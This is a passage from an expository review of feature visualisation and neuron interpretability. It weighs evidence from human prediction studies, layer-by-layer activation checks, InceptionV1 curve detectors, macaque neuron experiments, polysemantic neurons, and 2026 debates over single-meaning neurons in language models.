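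There is also some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people were only matching birds with birds. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the reference and query photographs in their 2021 study seldom belonged to the same ImageNet class, so people were usually matching something less obvious than the class, such as a colour, a texture or a shape.

Borowski and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because people want explanations of how networks handle natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthesis see its independence from photographs as an advantage, because it is supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. If it did, people should be able to apply that knowledge to photographs too.

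This reply is convincing if the goal is to predict responses to more photographs of the same kind. A reference that resembles the next input is better for that purpose, and it doesn't matter why it works. Dataset examples are also easy to collect, so a synthesis method that can't beat them is of little use here.

The reply is weaker when the inputs change. If every bird in the collection sits on a branch and the network will be used at sea, someone who has matched birds on branches with other birds on branches can't tell how the unit will respond to a gull on the water. The same is true of a planted trigger that no available photograph contains. The trigger-guessing surveys described earlier tested synthesis in that situation, but they didn't compare it with dataset examples. Forward prediction with ImageNet photographs is a good test of the use for which synthesised images are needed least.

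### What would test whether an image isolates the cause?

A fair test would focus on units whose dataset examples are ambiguous, such as a unit whose most activating photographs nearly always contain both a bird and a branch. Researchers could remove the bird from some photographs and the branch from others, and measure which change lowers the activation more. Participants would see one photograph with only the bird and one with only the branch, and predict which one activates the unit more.

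If two things, such as birds and branches, always appear together in the dataset examples, those examples can't help people predict which one activates the unit. People would have to guess, perhaps assuming that birds matter more than branches. The test would therefore need a group that sees no reference images, to measure how often such guesses are right, and enough units for which the guess is wrong. The researchers would also have to choose the units before looking at the synthesised images, or they might pick the ones whose synthesised images happen to be clear.

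In this test, people should score close to 100% when an image shows only what the unit responds to. An image should mislead them if the generator's prior has added a branch that the unit doesn't respond to, so the test would also compare strong and weak priors. Tools for the test exist, such as Augustin and colleagues' method for editing photos with a diffusion model.

The 2021 covering study came closest to such a test. It changed an image, measured the effect and asked people to predict it, including a group who saw no references. But the researchers chose photographs for their high activation, not because the references were ambiguous. In many of these photographs, the most important patch was probably part of the main object, which would explain why simple rules did so well. A large square can also hide several features at once. If it covers a dog's whole face, the result is the same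 whether the channel responds to the eyes, the nose or the fur.

The results from the group with blurred references are another reason to doubt that the task could have revealed an advantage. Their reference photographs were sharp only in the patch that activated the channel most, which made the important part almost obvious, yet this group scored no higher than the others. The equal scores for synthesised images and dataset examples are therefore weak evidence that both reveal the cause equally well.

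## Does the image match what happens inside the network?

People's guesses test a synthesised image only indirectly, because people can be right for the wrong reasons. Researchers can also examine the network's activations and weights directly. Two groups did this with InceptionV1, and their results seem to conflict. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes synthesised class images quite differently from photographs through most of its layers. Researchers at OpenAI spent months studying ten units that respond to curves, and found that the synthesised images agreed with every other kind of evidence they collected.

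### A layer-by-layer sanity check

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a synthesised picture activates a class output through the same intermediate units as photographs of that class. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so a good synthesised cat should activate the units that respond to those features. In the feather unit they had rigged, photographs and synthesised pictures reached the output by separate routes, and they wanted to know whether something similar happens in an unmodified network.

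They tested the class outputs of InceptionV1 because we know what each of these units is supposed to respond to. They made the pictures with the 2017 recipe. To compare two inputs at a given layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each input and measures how well the two rankings agree. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Two other similarity measures gave the same findings.

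A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. The researchers therefore measured three averages at each layer: the similarity between photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between a class's photographs and its synthesised picture (s_pic). They rescaled the last of these as

score = (s_pic − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

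A picture scores 1 if it resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would. For example, if the average similarity to the class's photographs is 0.60 for other photographs of the class, 0.40 for photographs of something else and 0.42 for the picture, the score is 0.1.

The scores were close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizzas were at least as similar to photographs of cats as a synthesised cat was. The later rise doesn't reassure Geirhos and colleagues, because similar activations near the output can come from different paths. The search also raises the class score directly, which pushes the last few layers towards whatever produces a high score.

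They accept that a useful picture could differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. A difference in the middle layers is a bigger problem. The 2017 work describes those layers as responding to parts of objects, and a picture meant to explain the class should contain those parts.

They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion from one network, one way of making pictures and only the class outputs. They also point out that passing the test wouldn't prove a picture trustworthy, just as an X-ray without a fracture doesn't prove that a patient is healthy. They recommend using synthesised pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always looking at dataset examples as well. (In the same paper, they prove limits on what anyone can infer from a maximum alone.)

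### Methods that pass the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with a different correlation measure and also found that ordinary synthesised pictures fail it. Its own method starts the search from a photograph instead of noise. It raises the chosen unit's activation, but subtracts a penalty when the activations in another layer move away from those the photograph produced:

maximise f(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

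Here x₀ is the photograph, g gives the activations of the chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty on an early layer, the search exaggerated details already in the photograph. Penalising changes to the pixels instead produced faint patterns across the image. A penalty on a very deep layer let new objects appear everywhere.

At the right λ, the accentuated images were more similar to a class's photographs than those photographs were to one another. The researchers call these "supernatural images". With λ at zero, the network processed the images more like ordinary synthesised ones. The high similarity scores are partly due to the method, since the search starts from a real photograph and the penalty keeps the activations close to that photograph's.

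Tagade and Rumbelow started from noise and still got high scores. They made pictures for 11 randomly chosen classes and compared each picture's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. By rank correlation, their pictures were closer to this average than individual photographs were in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1. Rank correlation ignores how large the activations are, so they also measured the absolute differences. By that measure, their pictures were closer in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1.

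They also published three pairs of pictures for ResNet-18, with the rank correlation averaged over all layers.

| Class | 2017 recipe | Prototype Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Flute | 0.31 | 0.54 |

These are large improvements on the same network, although Tagade and Rumbelow had tuned their random movements to raise the same score on another class. The failure Geirhos and colleagues found therefore doesn't occur in every picture made by increasing a class score.

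A synthetic picture can be closer to a class's photographs than they are to each other. Suppose half the variation in each photograph's activations comes from features the whole class shares, and half from its own background, lighting and other details. Two photographs of the class then have a correlation of 0.5. A picture containing only the shared features has a correlation of about 0.71 with each photograph, because only one of the two inputs has unrelated details. If photographs from different classes have a correlation of 0, the rescaled score is 1.4. We'd therefore expect a picture of a class's typical features to score above 1, but those features could still include a background that most of the photographs share.

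VITAL goes further by explicitly searching for images whose activations match those of real images. Görgün and colleagues took photographs and synthesised pictures of five dog breeds and plotted their activations in the layer before the class outputs, on a flat map that places similar inputs close together. The photographs formed five clusters, with VITAL's pictures near their centres. Pictures made with the 2017 recipe landed at nearly the same point, away from every cluster. ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3% of that recipe's class pictures to the intended class, so on this network the mismatch can extend to the output.

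VITAL's pictures land in the right clusters on the map, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because the search is designed to put them there. DeepInversion's pictures landed in the right clusters too, yet Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them. A picture can evidently produce the right activations without being recognisable to people.

### Ten units that respond to curves

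OpenAI's evidence concerns units much nearer the input. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way. Some researchers doubted that units in a network detect anything a person could name, and the group wanted a case strong enough to persuade them.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) began with synthesised pictures. Every search produced a curve, even when they rewarded the search for making the pictures different from one another. They argue that this establishes a causal link between the curve and the unit's activation, because the search adds things to a picture only to raise the activation. This is a little overstated, since constraints on the search also shape the picture. But a preference for smooth images can't explain why one unit gets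 a curve facing left and another gets a curve facing up.

The pictures also unexpectedly showed short lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, which the researchers call combing. They offer several possible explanations. Curves in photographs often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. The units may also help to detect fur, or combing may just be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

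Cammarata and colleagues also sampled dataset examples from the full range of activations, concentrating on unit 3b:379, which activates positively in only about 11% of cases. The images that activated it most contained curves like the one in its synthesised picture. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no curve. The lowest values, before ReLU set them to zero, came from curves facing more than 45 degrees away. The unit's response therefore falls gradually as images become less like the picture, which the picture alone could not show.

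Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve and curves facing the wrong way. The groups separated well by activation, but strong activations are very rare, so the researchers also estimated how much each group contributes to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55%.

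This leaves 45% for images that didn't seem to contain the right kind of curve. The researchers put this down to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and there is some support for that. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that afterimages made it hard to judge the subtle ones. When the researchers visualised what had activated the unit in images labelled as neither curves nor imperfect curves, many of the images turned out to contain faint curves. But these visualisations were themselves synthesised, so they aren't an independent check on what synthesis shows.

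Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most were photographs of clocks, which raises the same problem as the bird on the branch. Cammarata and colleagues could use an exact form of attribution here because the unit's activation before ReLU is a weighted sum, so each unit in the previous layer contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. They conclude from these contributions that 3b:379 was responding to the curves in the images.

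### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

The group also tested the units by changing one property of an image at a time. When they rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its activation gradually fell and the detector for the next orientation became more active. This suggests that the units detect the same feature at different orientations, which would be hard to establish from separate pictures of each unit.

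Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of their curves, so the researchers drew curves and varied both. These simple drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and the drawings that activated them most matched the angle and curvature in the synthesised pictures. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp corners partly activated a unit when one side lay along the curve it responds to most, and the activation increased as the researchers rounded the corner.

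Of these tests, drawings probably isolate the cause best. A drawn arc has no clock, wheel or fur around it, and nobody used the network's gradient to make it. If the synthesised pictures had activated the units through some hidden texture, we would not expect a plain arc of the same shape to activate them so strongly.

The drawings also showed something the pictures hadn't, which is that barely visible changes to an arc moved the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile for this reason, and suspect that small changes to individual pixels could affect them even more. "Curve detector" describes the unit's main behaviour well, but someone who knew only that description would make large errors in predicting its activation on some nearly identical images.

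### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

All these tests use particular inputs. The weights also give information about untried inputs, because they determine how the unit combines whatever the previous layer outputs. Olah and colleagues examined the connections between the curve detectors in mixed3b and simpler ones in the layer before. Each connection is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Where the two units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later unit responds to small pieces of curve at each point along a larger one. Where they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

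In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes use the curve detectors, as one would expect if the detectors represent curves. Together, these connections explain how the network computes the response and what it uses the response for, neither of which a synthesised picture can show. The reading is still incomplete because it combines two steps into one grid, ignores a ReLU between them, and leaves the purpose of many smaller weights unexplained.

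The last test in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) was to build the circuit from scratch, setting the weights of a new network by hand according to the paper's account of how the original works. The new units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of angles and radii. This is a demanding test, because nobody could choose the weights from a vague description such as "responds to curves". But it shows only that the account is sufficient to reproduce the response to drawings. The original units could still do other things, and the hand-built ones don't copy the originals' tolerance of different colours and textures.

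Olah and colleagues say the evidence doesn't rule out a second kind of image that activates the units, but that any such images must be rare or have a weaker effect.

Later work supports the basic account but corrects one part of it. Together, the ten units were supposed to cover every orientation, but they left gaps. The original researchers thought units responding to two different orientations helped fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawings. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to the missing orientations. The descriptions of individual units held up, but anyone who studied only single neurons would have missed part of the family.

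Gorton also found that a popular software library's copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one type of layer, and that this difference changed the network's behaviour significantly. Two studies of "InceptionV1" may therefore have used slightly different networks.

### Why do the two results differ?

The results are compatible. The curve studies tested whether pictures of certain early units describe those units correctly, while Geirhos and colleagues tested whether pictures of class outputs activate earlier layers the way natural images do. A unit in mixed3b can be a good curve detector with an accurate picture even if a synthesised cat activates it differently from a real cat. Geirhos and colleagues didn't run their check on pictures of the curve detectors, so we don't know how those pictures would score.

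Depth probably explains some of the difference. Only a few layers separate a curve detector from the pixels, and the researchers could trace every connection back to the input. A class output comes after the whole network, so a search can raise it in many more ways without using the features found in photographs. But even for one early channel in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, the synthesised images didn't show that the direction of stripes mattered.

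The choice of units matters too. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves because they are easy to draw and only a small step from edges, which most researchers already accepted. The work took months instead of the week they expected, so nobody is likely to repeat it for a random sample of units. Looking back, they say they had understood the basics at first glance, from the synthesised pictures and dataset examples. That is encouraging, but to know how often a first glance is right, we would also need to count the units for which it was wrong.

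It is also unclear what "the same processing" should mean. The sanity check compares all the activations in a layer, whether or not they affect the class output, so a synthesised picture could correctly show what drives the output and still fail. Suppose a layer has five units, and the output depends only on the first. A photograph gives activations of 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a synthesised picture gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The rank correlation is 0, although the output receives the same signal in both cases.

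*Zoom In* describes a unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either way. Its synthesised picture has an impossible geometry, but dataset examples confirm that response. This suggests that a picture with the right parts in an impossible arrangement might activate much of the network unnaturally and still be informative about the unit.

The check may give the worst scores to the pictures that are most useful for finding faults. For the planted trojan that made a network label forks as cicadas, the ideal result would be a synthesised fork. But its activations in the middle layers should resemble those of forks, so it would score badly when compared with photographs of cicadas. A method tuned to do well on the check might produce a typical cicada and hide the fault.

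A better check would weight each activation by how much it affects the unit being studied, as the attribution for the curve detectors does for a single layer. It could also compare the picture with any images that activate the unit strongly, instead of only those with the right label. The fork would then pass, because photographs of forks activate the "cicada" output too. The synthesised cat might still fail to match after the irrelevant activations were removed, and the case against it would then be stronger than it is now.

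The curve researchers used the synthesised picture as a first hypothesis and tested it in several other ways, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend.

### Images synthesised for living neurons

Neuroscientists have used synthesis on animals, where nobody can read the weights. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo studied V4, a region in the middle of the macaque visual system, in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). They modelled the recorded sites in V4 with an artificial network, synthesised images that the model predicted would have a chosen effect on those sites, and showed the images to the monkeys.

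One aim was to raise a site's firing above the highest level that natural images produced. The synthesised images did this, producing about 40% more activity on average than natural images. A harder aim was to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. The researchers describe their control over populations of neurons as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

Two other groups published related experiments in 2019. Walker and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, then synthesised images that activated the real neurons more strongly than natural images did. Ponce and colleagues did not use a model of the neurons. They showed monkeys pictures from an image generator, recorded how strongly a neuron fired, and kept the generator's input codes for the pictures that made it fire most. They then varied those codes to make the next set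 of pictures.

These experiments have one advantage over tests inside an artificial network. Bashivan and colleagues used the model's gradient to search for images, but tested the images on monkey neurons. Noise that exploits a quirk of the model would have no particular reason to work on those neurons, so the images must capture something the model and the neurons have in common.

A strong response still doesn't explain how the brain produces it. The researchers couldn't compare the routes that natural and synthesised images took through the monkey's visual system, the way Geirhos and colleagues could in InceptionV1. The team said, in an account carried by Neuroscience News, that the models were already useful whether or not anyone understands how they work. Firing beyond the natural range is a success when the aim is to control neurons, but it is a reason for caution in describing what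 they do in everyday vision.

There are also some hints that brains and artificial networks share the features themselves. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* found units in an image classifier that fit a model of how V4 neurons respond to the curvature of outlines. The same researchers had earlier developed that model from work on the brain. Cammarata and colleagues mention an experiment that ran a search similar to feature visualisation on a V4 neuron in a macaque. One of the most activating images was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards. It resembles the combing in InceptionV1's curve detectors, though they consider it only weak evidence that combing also occurs in brains.

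## What can an image show of a unit that responds to several things?

Every image synthesised for a curve detector showed a curve, even when the researchers rewarded variety. Some other units respond to several different things. For example, unit 4e:55, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a single synthesised image can easily leave one of them out.

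### What one maximum leaves out

Suppose the best picture of a cat gives a unit an activation of 10, and the best picture of a car gives it 9. If every series of small changes from the car to the cat lowers the activation at some point, both pictures are local maxima, and the starting noise determines which one a search reaches. Someone who runs 20 searches and keeps only the strongest result will see a cat, even if half the searches found cars.

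The picture may also combine the two. If a cat in one corner and a car in another both add to the activation, the picture that activates the unit most contains both, often as overlapping fragments. A viewer then can't tell whether the unit needs the combination or would respond to either one alone.

An image that maximizes a unit's activation also doesn't show what lowers that activation. Take a unit that computes 3v − 2r, where v measures how much of a V shape the image contains and r how much of a round shape, each from 0 to 1. The image that activates it most has a V and nothing round. Synthesis could easily produce the same image for a unit that computes 3v. But an image with both shapes, where v and r are both 1, activates the first unit at 1 and the second at 3.

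Searching for the picture that minimises the activation distinguishes these two units. The search finds a round shape for the first unit but adds nothing for the second, because any picture without a V is already a minimum. The researcher has to minimise the value before ReLU, because ReLU leaves no gradient to follow below zero. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published minimising pictures next to maximising ones, with dataset examples from the range in between.

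### Separate pictures for separate preferences

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) tried to make a separate picture for each kind of image a unit responds to. Their example in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* is the "grocery store" output of an ImageNet classifier, which has to respond to both storefronts and rows of produce. An ordinary search for an image that activates the unit tended to mix the two, with colours and scales that didn't belong together.

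One method collects photographs that the unit should respond to and records the activations each one produces in a late layer. It groups photographs with similar activations into clusters, then averages the photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. Each average is a blurry image with roughly the right colours and layout. Gradient ascent starts from these averages instead of from noise, so ten clusters give ten pictures.

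The method can only start from kinds of image that the collection contains, so it loses some of the independence from data that makes synthesis attractive. The average can also leave traces in the final image that don't affect the unit.

A diversity objective needs no photographs. The researcher synthesises several pictures at once and subtracts a penalty for similarity:

maximise Σₐ f(xₐ) − λ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), with the second sum over all pairs of pictures

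Here G is a table with an entry for every pair of channels in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions. The table records which features occur together but not where, so moving a cat across the picture hardly changes it.

For the unit with activations of 10 for a cat and 9 for a car, suppose two cats have a similarity of 1, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0. A pair of cats then scores 20 − λ and a mixed pair scores 19, so the car appears once λ is greater than 1. Now suppose another unit responds only to cats, also with an activation of 10, and the best picture without a cat gives an activation of 4. At λ = 8, two cats score 12 and the mixed pair scores 14, so the search returns a second picture that activates the unit only weakly. Reporting each picture's activation would reveal this. Olah and colleagues also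 warned in 2017 that the pressure for diversity can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

Both methods separate kinds of picture, which may not correspond to the different features a unit responds to. A late layer represents cats and cars quite differently, so clustering would put them in different groups even if the unit responded to a single shape they share.

### Superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. For several years, the leading explanation was superposition. Under this explanation, a network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as few of the features occur in the same input.

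For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative are enough to represent three features:

| Feature in the image | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Bread | 0 | −1 |

A later unit can detect cats by computing 0.87A + 0.5B. A cat gives it about 1, while a car or a loaf of bread gives it about −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. If a cat and a car appear together, A is 0 and B is 1, so the later unit gives only 0.5. Some combinations cause worse errors. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* fits five concepts into two neurons and warns that the network might mistake a dog together with a heart for an apple.

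Studied alone, neuron B appears to respond to cats and cars. The picture that activates it most contains both, because together they raise its activation to 1. This picture correctly shows what B responds to, but not that the network uses A to tell cats from cars. If superposition is the right explanation, there is also no point in asking what cats and cars have in common, because the network could have paired cats with almost anything that rarely appears beside them.

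### The cat-and-car unit

The 2017 work on feature visualisation had already used a diversity objective on 4e:55 and produced images of cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues then made the unit the standard example of polysemanticity. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction for general readers, illustrates the idea with synthesised pictures of a unit that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

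*Zoom In* considers whether the cats and cars might share some feature, and rejects the idea on the basis of the synthesised pictures. These show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the paper finds no subtle feature common to all of them.

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He describes opening a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times, and for once spending a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show. He concluded that 4e:55 is a V-shape neuron. He didn't need a better synthesis method to reach this idea.

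According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the V appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists a dobermann's face and a snail's shell as things that don't activate it. The table compares these responses with what we would expect under each interpretation.

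| Image | If it responds to cats and car fronts | If it responds to V shapes | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | None | Strong | Activates the unit |
| V-shaped flames | None | Strong | Activate the unit |
| Nose of a bullet train | Perhaps some | Strong | Activates the unit |
| Fox's face | Perhaps some | Strong | Activates the unit |
| Dobermann's face or snail's shell | None | None | Doesn't activate the unit |
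| Rounded shapes | None | None, or a negative response | Suppress the unit |

The pool table and the flames are the best evidence for the V shape, because we wouldn't expect a unit for cats and cars to respond to them. The dobermann and the snail don't help us choose between the two interpretations, since neither predicts a response. Suppression by rounded shapes fits the V shape better. A unit that measures how pointed something is might well respond negatively to rounded things, whereas superposition doesn't explain why the things that suppress a unit would resemble each other.

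But a list of examples doesn't show how often the V-shape interpretation fails. Even for the curve detector 3b:379, curves accounted for only 55% of the average output when Cammarata sorted images by hand. A similar count for 4e:55 would show how much of its output comes from V shapes. Plain drawings of Vs at different angles would test more directly whether V shapes cause the unit to respond, as drawn arcs did for the curve detectors.

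Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revision clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker than saying that the unit responds only to V shapes, and easier to reconcile with the old pictures. A hypothetical unit might compute 2v + c + k, where v is a V shape, c is a cat's eyes and whiskers, and k is shiny car bodywork. A pointed cat's face and an angled car front both give it 3, a pool table's corner gives it 2, and a round-faced cat gives it 1. Describing this unit as a detector of cats and cars would not predict its response to the pool table, while describing it as a detector of V shapes would not predict that the pointed cat's face activates it more than the pool table does.

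Pictures synthesised to activate this imaginary unit would contain whiskers and bodywork, as the pictures in *Zoom In* did. They would also contain Vs, which a viewer could easily overlook. So the researchers may have been right that the eyes and whiskers raised the activation of 4e:55, but wrong to conclude that the cats and cars had nothing in common. The pictures showed several things that activate the unit, but not which description of them would best predict its response to a new image.

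People tend to describe such pictures by naming objects, which may be why the shape went unnoticed. Cammarata now asks himself how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. He reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. But someone who looks hard enough can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a shared feature is a useful description only if it also predicts which images won't activate the unit.

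### What "one main job" means in a language model

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In many recent language models, each neuron computes two numbers from the text, a gate g and a value u, and outputs

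a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.9, so the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the signal that later layers receive. Strong positive and negative activations therefore change that signal in opposite directions. They can have different effects, and different texts can produce them. Activation maximisation finds inputs only for the positive activations, so studying the negative ones requires minimising the activation instead.

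Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main function, and a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole. Even then, the two functions could be unrelated.

The count also depends on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata says it changes with how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. He warns that the 90% figure is only a rough guide.

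Cammarata explains much of the remaining variety through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new responses during training that grow out of its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last among the neuron's strongest inputs would probably think they were unrelated. Another neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

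Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since two people can agree on which texts activate the "do it yourself" neuron and still disagree about whether it has a single meaning.

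Nanda's other objection matters more for anyone who relies on synthesised inputs. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could take part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. A search that maximises the pointed-object neuron alone would not reveal this. He also argues that full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect into circuits.

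Other critics were blunter. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

The 90% isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in GPT-2 XL in 2023, though supporters often compare them. The figures come from different models, and the 90% is a share of poles, not neurons. A closer comparison is his new estimate that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Since the model hasn't changed, the increase from 1.7% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

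### Do the strongest inputs matter most?

A companion study gives some support for interpreting a neuron from its strongest inputs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same family. In each pass, they switched off whichever 92.2% of neuron activations were weakest in the part of the model they studied. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

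The top 3% is still a far wider range than a search explores. In a collection of ten billion tokens, it covers about 300 million, while a synthesised input may activate the unit more strongly than any of them. When people made predictions from synthesised images, their accuracy fell almost to chance for photographs around the 99th percentile, which would be well inside this range. That result came from image models and may not carry over, but the 2026 finding gives researchers a reason to sample the whole upper range instead of studying only the maximum.

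Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a language model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activated the neuron. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely contains near misses. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that their procedure could repair.

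Using the agents' descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token collection. This confirms that a description captures something that strongly activates the neuron, but the neuron may respond to other things too. For example, the study's "Colorado" neuron has a rare second mode for "tornado", which texts about Colorado would never reveal. The researchers found that most neurons have one mode or a single dominant one, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

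In January 2026, researchers reported that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the effect of the circuits behind some language-model behaviour. This makes it practical to study those circuits neuron by neuron, which weakens the case for avoiding neurons. But a neuron can be important to a circuit and still respond to several unrelated things.

### When the inputs differ but the effect is the same

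A neuron's strongest inputs can also give the wrong idea of what it contributes to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automatic description of when the neuron activates didn't mention "John".

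This neuron has its main effect when its activation is negative. Its gate is open (g is positive) only for negative activations. SiLU(g) never falls below about −0.28, so when the gate is closed, even a large u produces a fairly small activation. Maximising the neuron would therefore find inputs that have little to do with its main effect. Minimising it might find texts about password cracking or the Gospels, but someone would still have to look at the output to discover "John".

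Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence that a neuron's output rarely mixes unrelated concepts, but it doesn't show that the inputs that activate the neuron are related, and synthesis works on those inputs. For a neuron like the "John" neuron, a diversity objective might correctly return two unrelated kinds of text without showing why the neuron responds to both.

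### Changing the unit

The other response to polysemantic units is to choose different units. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where each d is a direction in the layer, each a is the activation of one feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features. There can be far more features than neurons, so features that share a neuron can each get a direction of their own.

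In the example with two neurons, an ideal sparse autoencoder would recover separate directions for cats, cars and bread. The cat feature's activation would be 1 for a cat alone and 0.5 for a cat with a car. Maximizing this feature would therefore remove the car from the image, while maximizing neuron B would add it.

The synthesis hardly changes. The gradient passes back from the feature through the sparse autoencoder and the network to the image. But most features are inactive for any given input, including the noise that a search starts from. If a ReLU has set the feature to zero, the gradient is also zero and the search can't begin. To avoid this, the researcher can maximise the value before the ReLU, align the layer's activations with the feature's direction, or start from an image that already activates the feature.

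Gorton showed in 2024 that this approach works on InceptionV1. The sparse autoencoders found the missing curve detectors and split some, but not all, of the polysemantic neurons in the early layers into features that each responded to fewer kinds of image. Gorton did not study the deeper layer that contains 4e:55. In psychophysical experiments on image models, people also found features of this kind easier to interpret than single neurons.

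When a direction mixes two features, the picture synthesised for it can combine both. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026) gives an example from DINOv3, an image model that turns each picture into a list of 384 numbers. Jensen synthesised pictures for many directions in this space, including one that produced corn kernels and another that produced a triumphal arch. The picture for the sum of these two directions showed an arch made of corn kernels.

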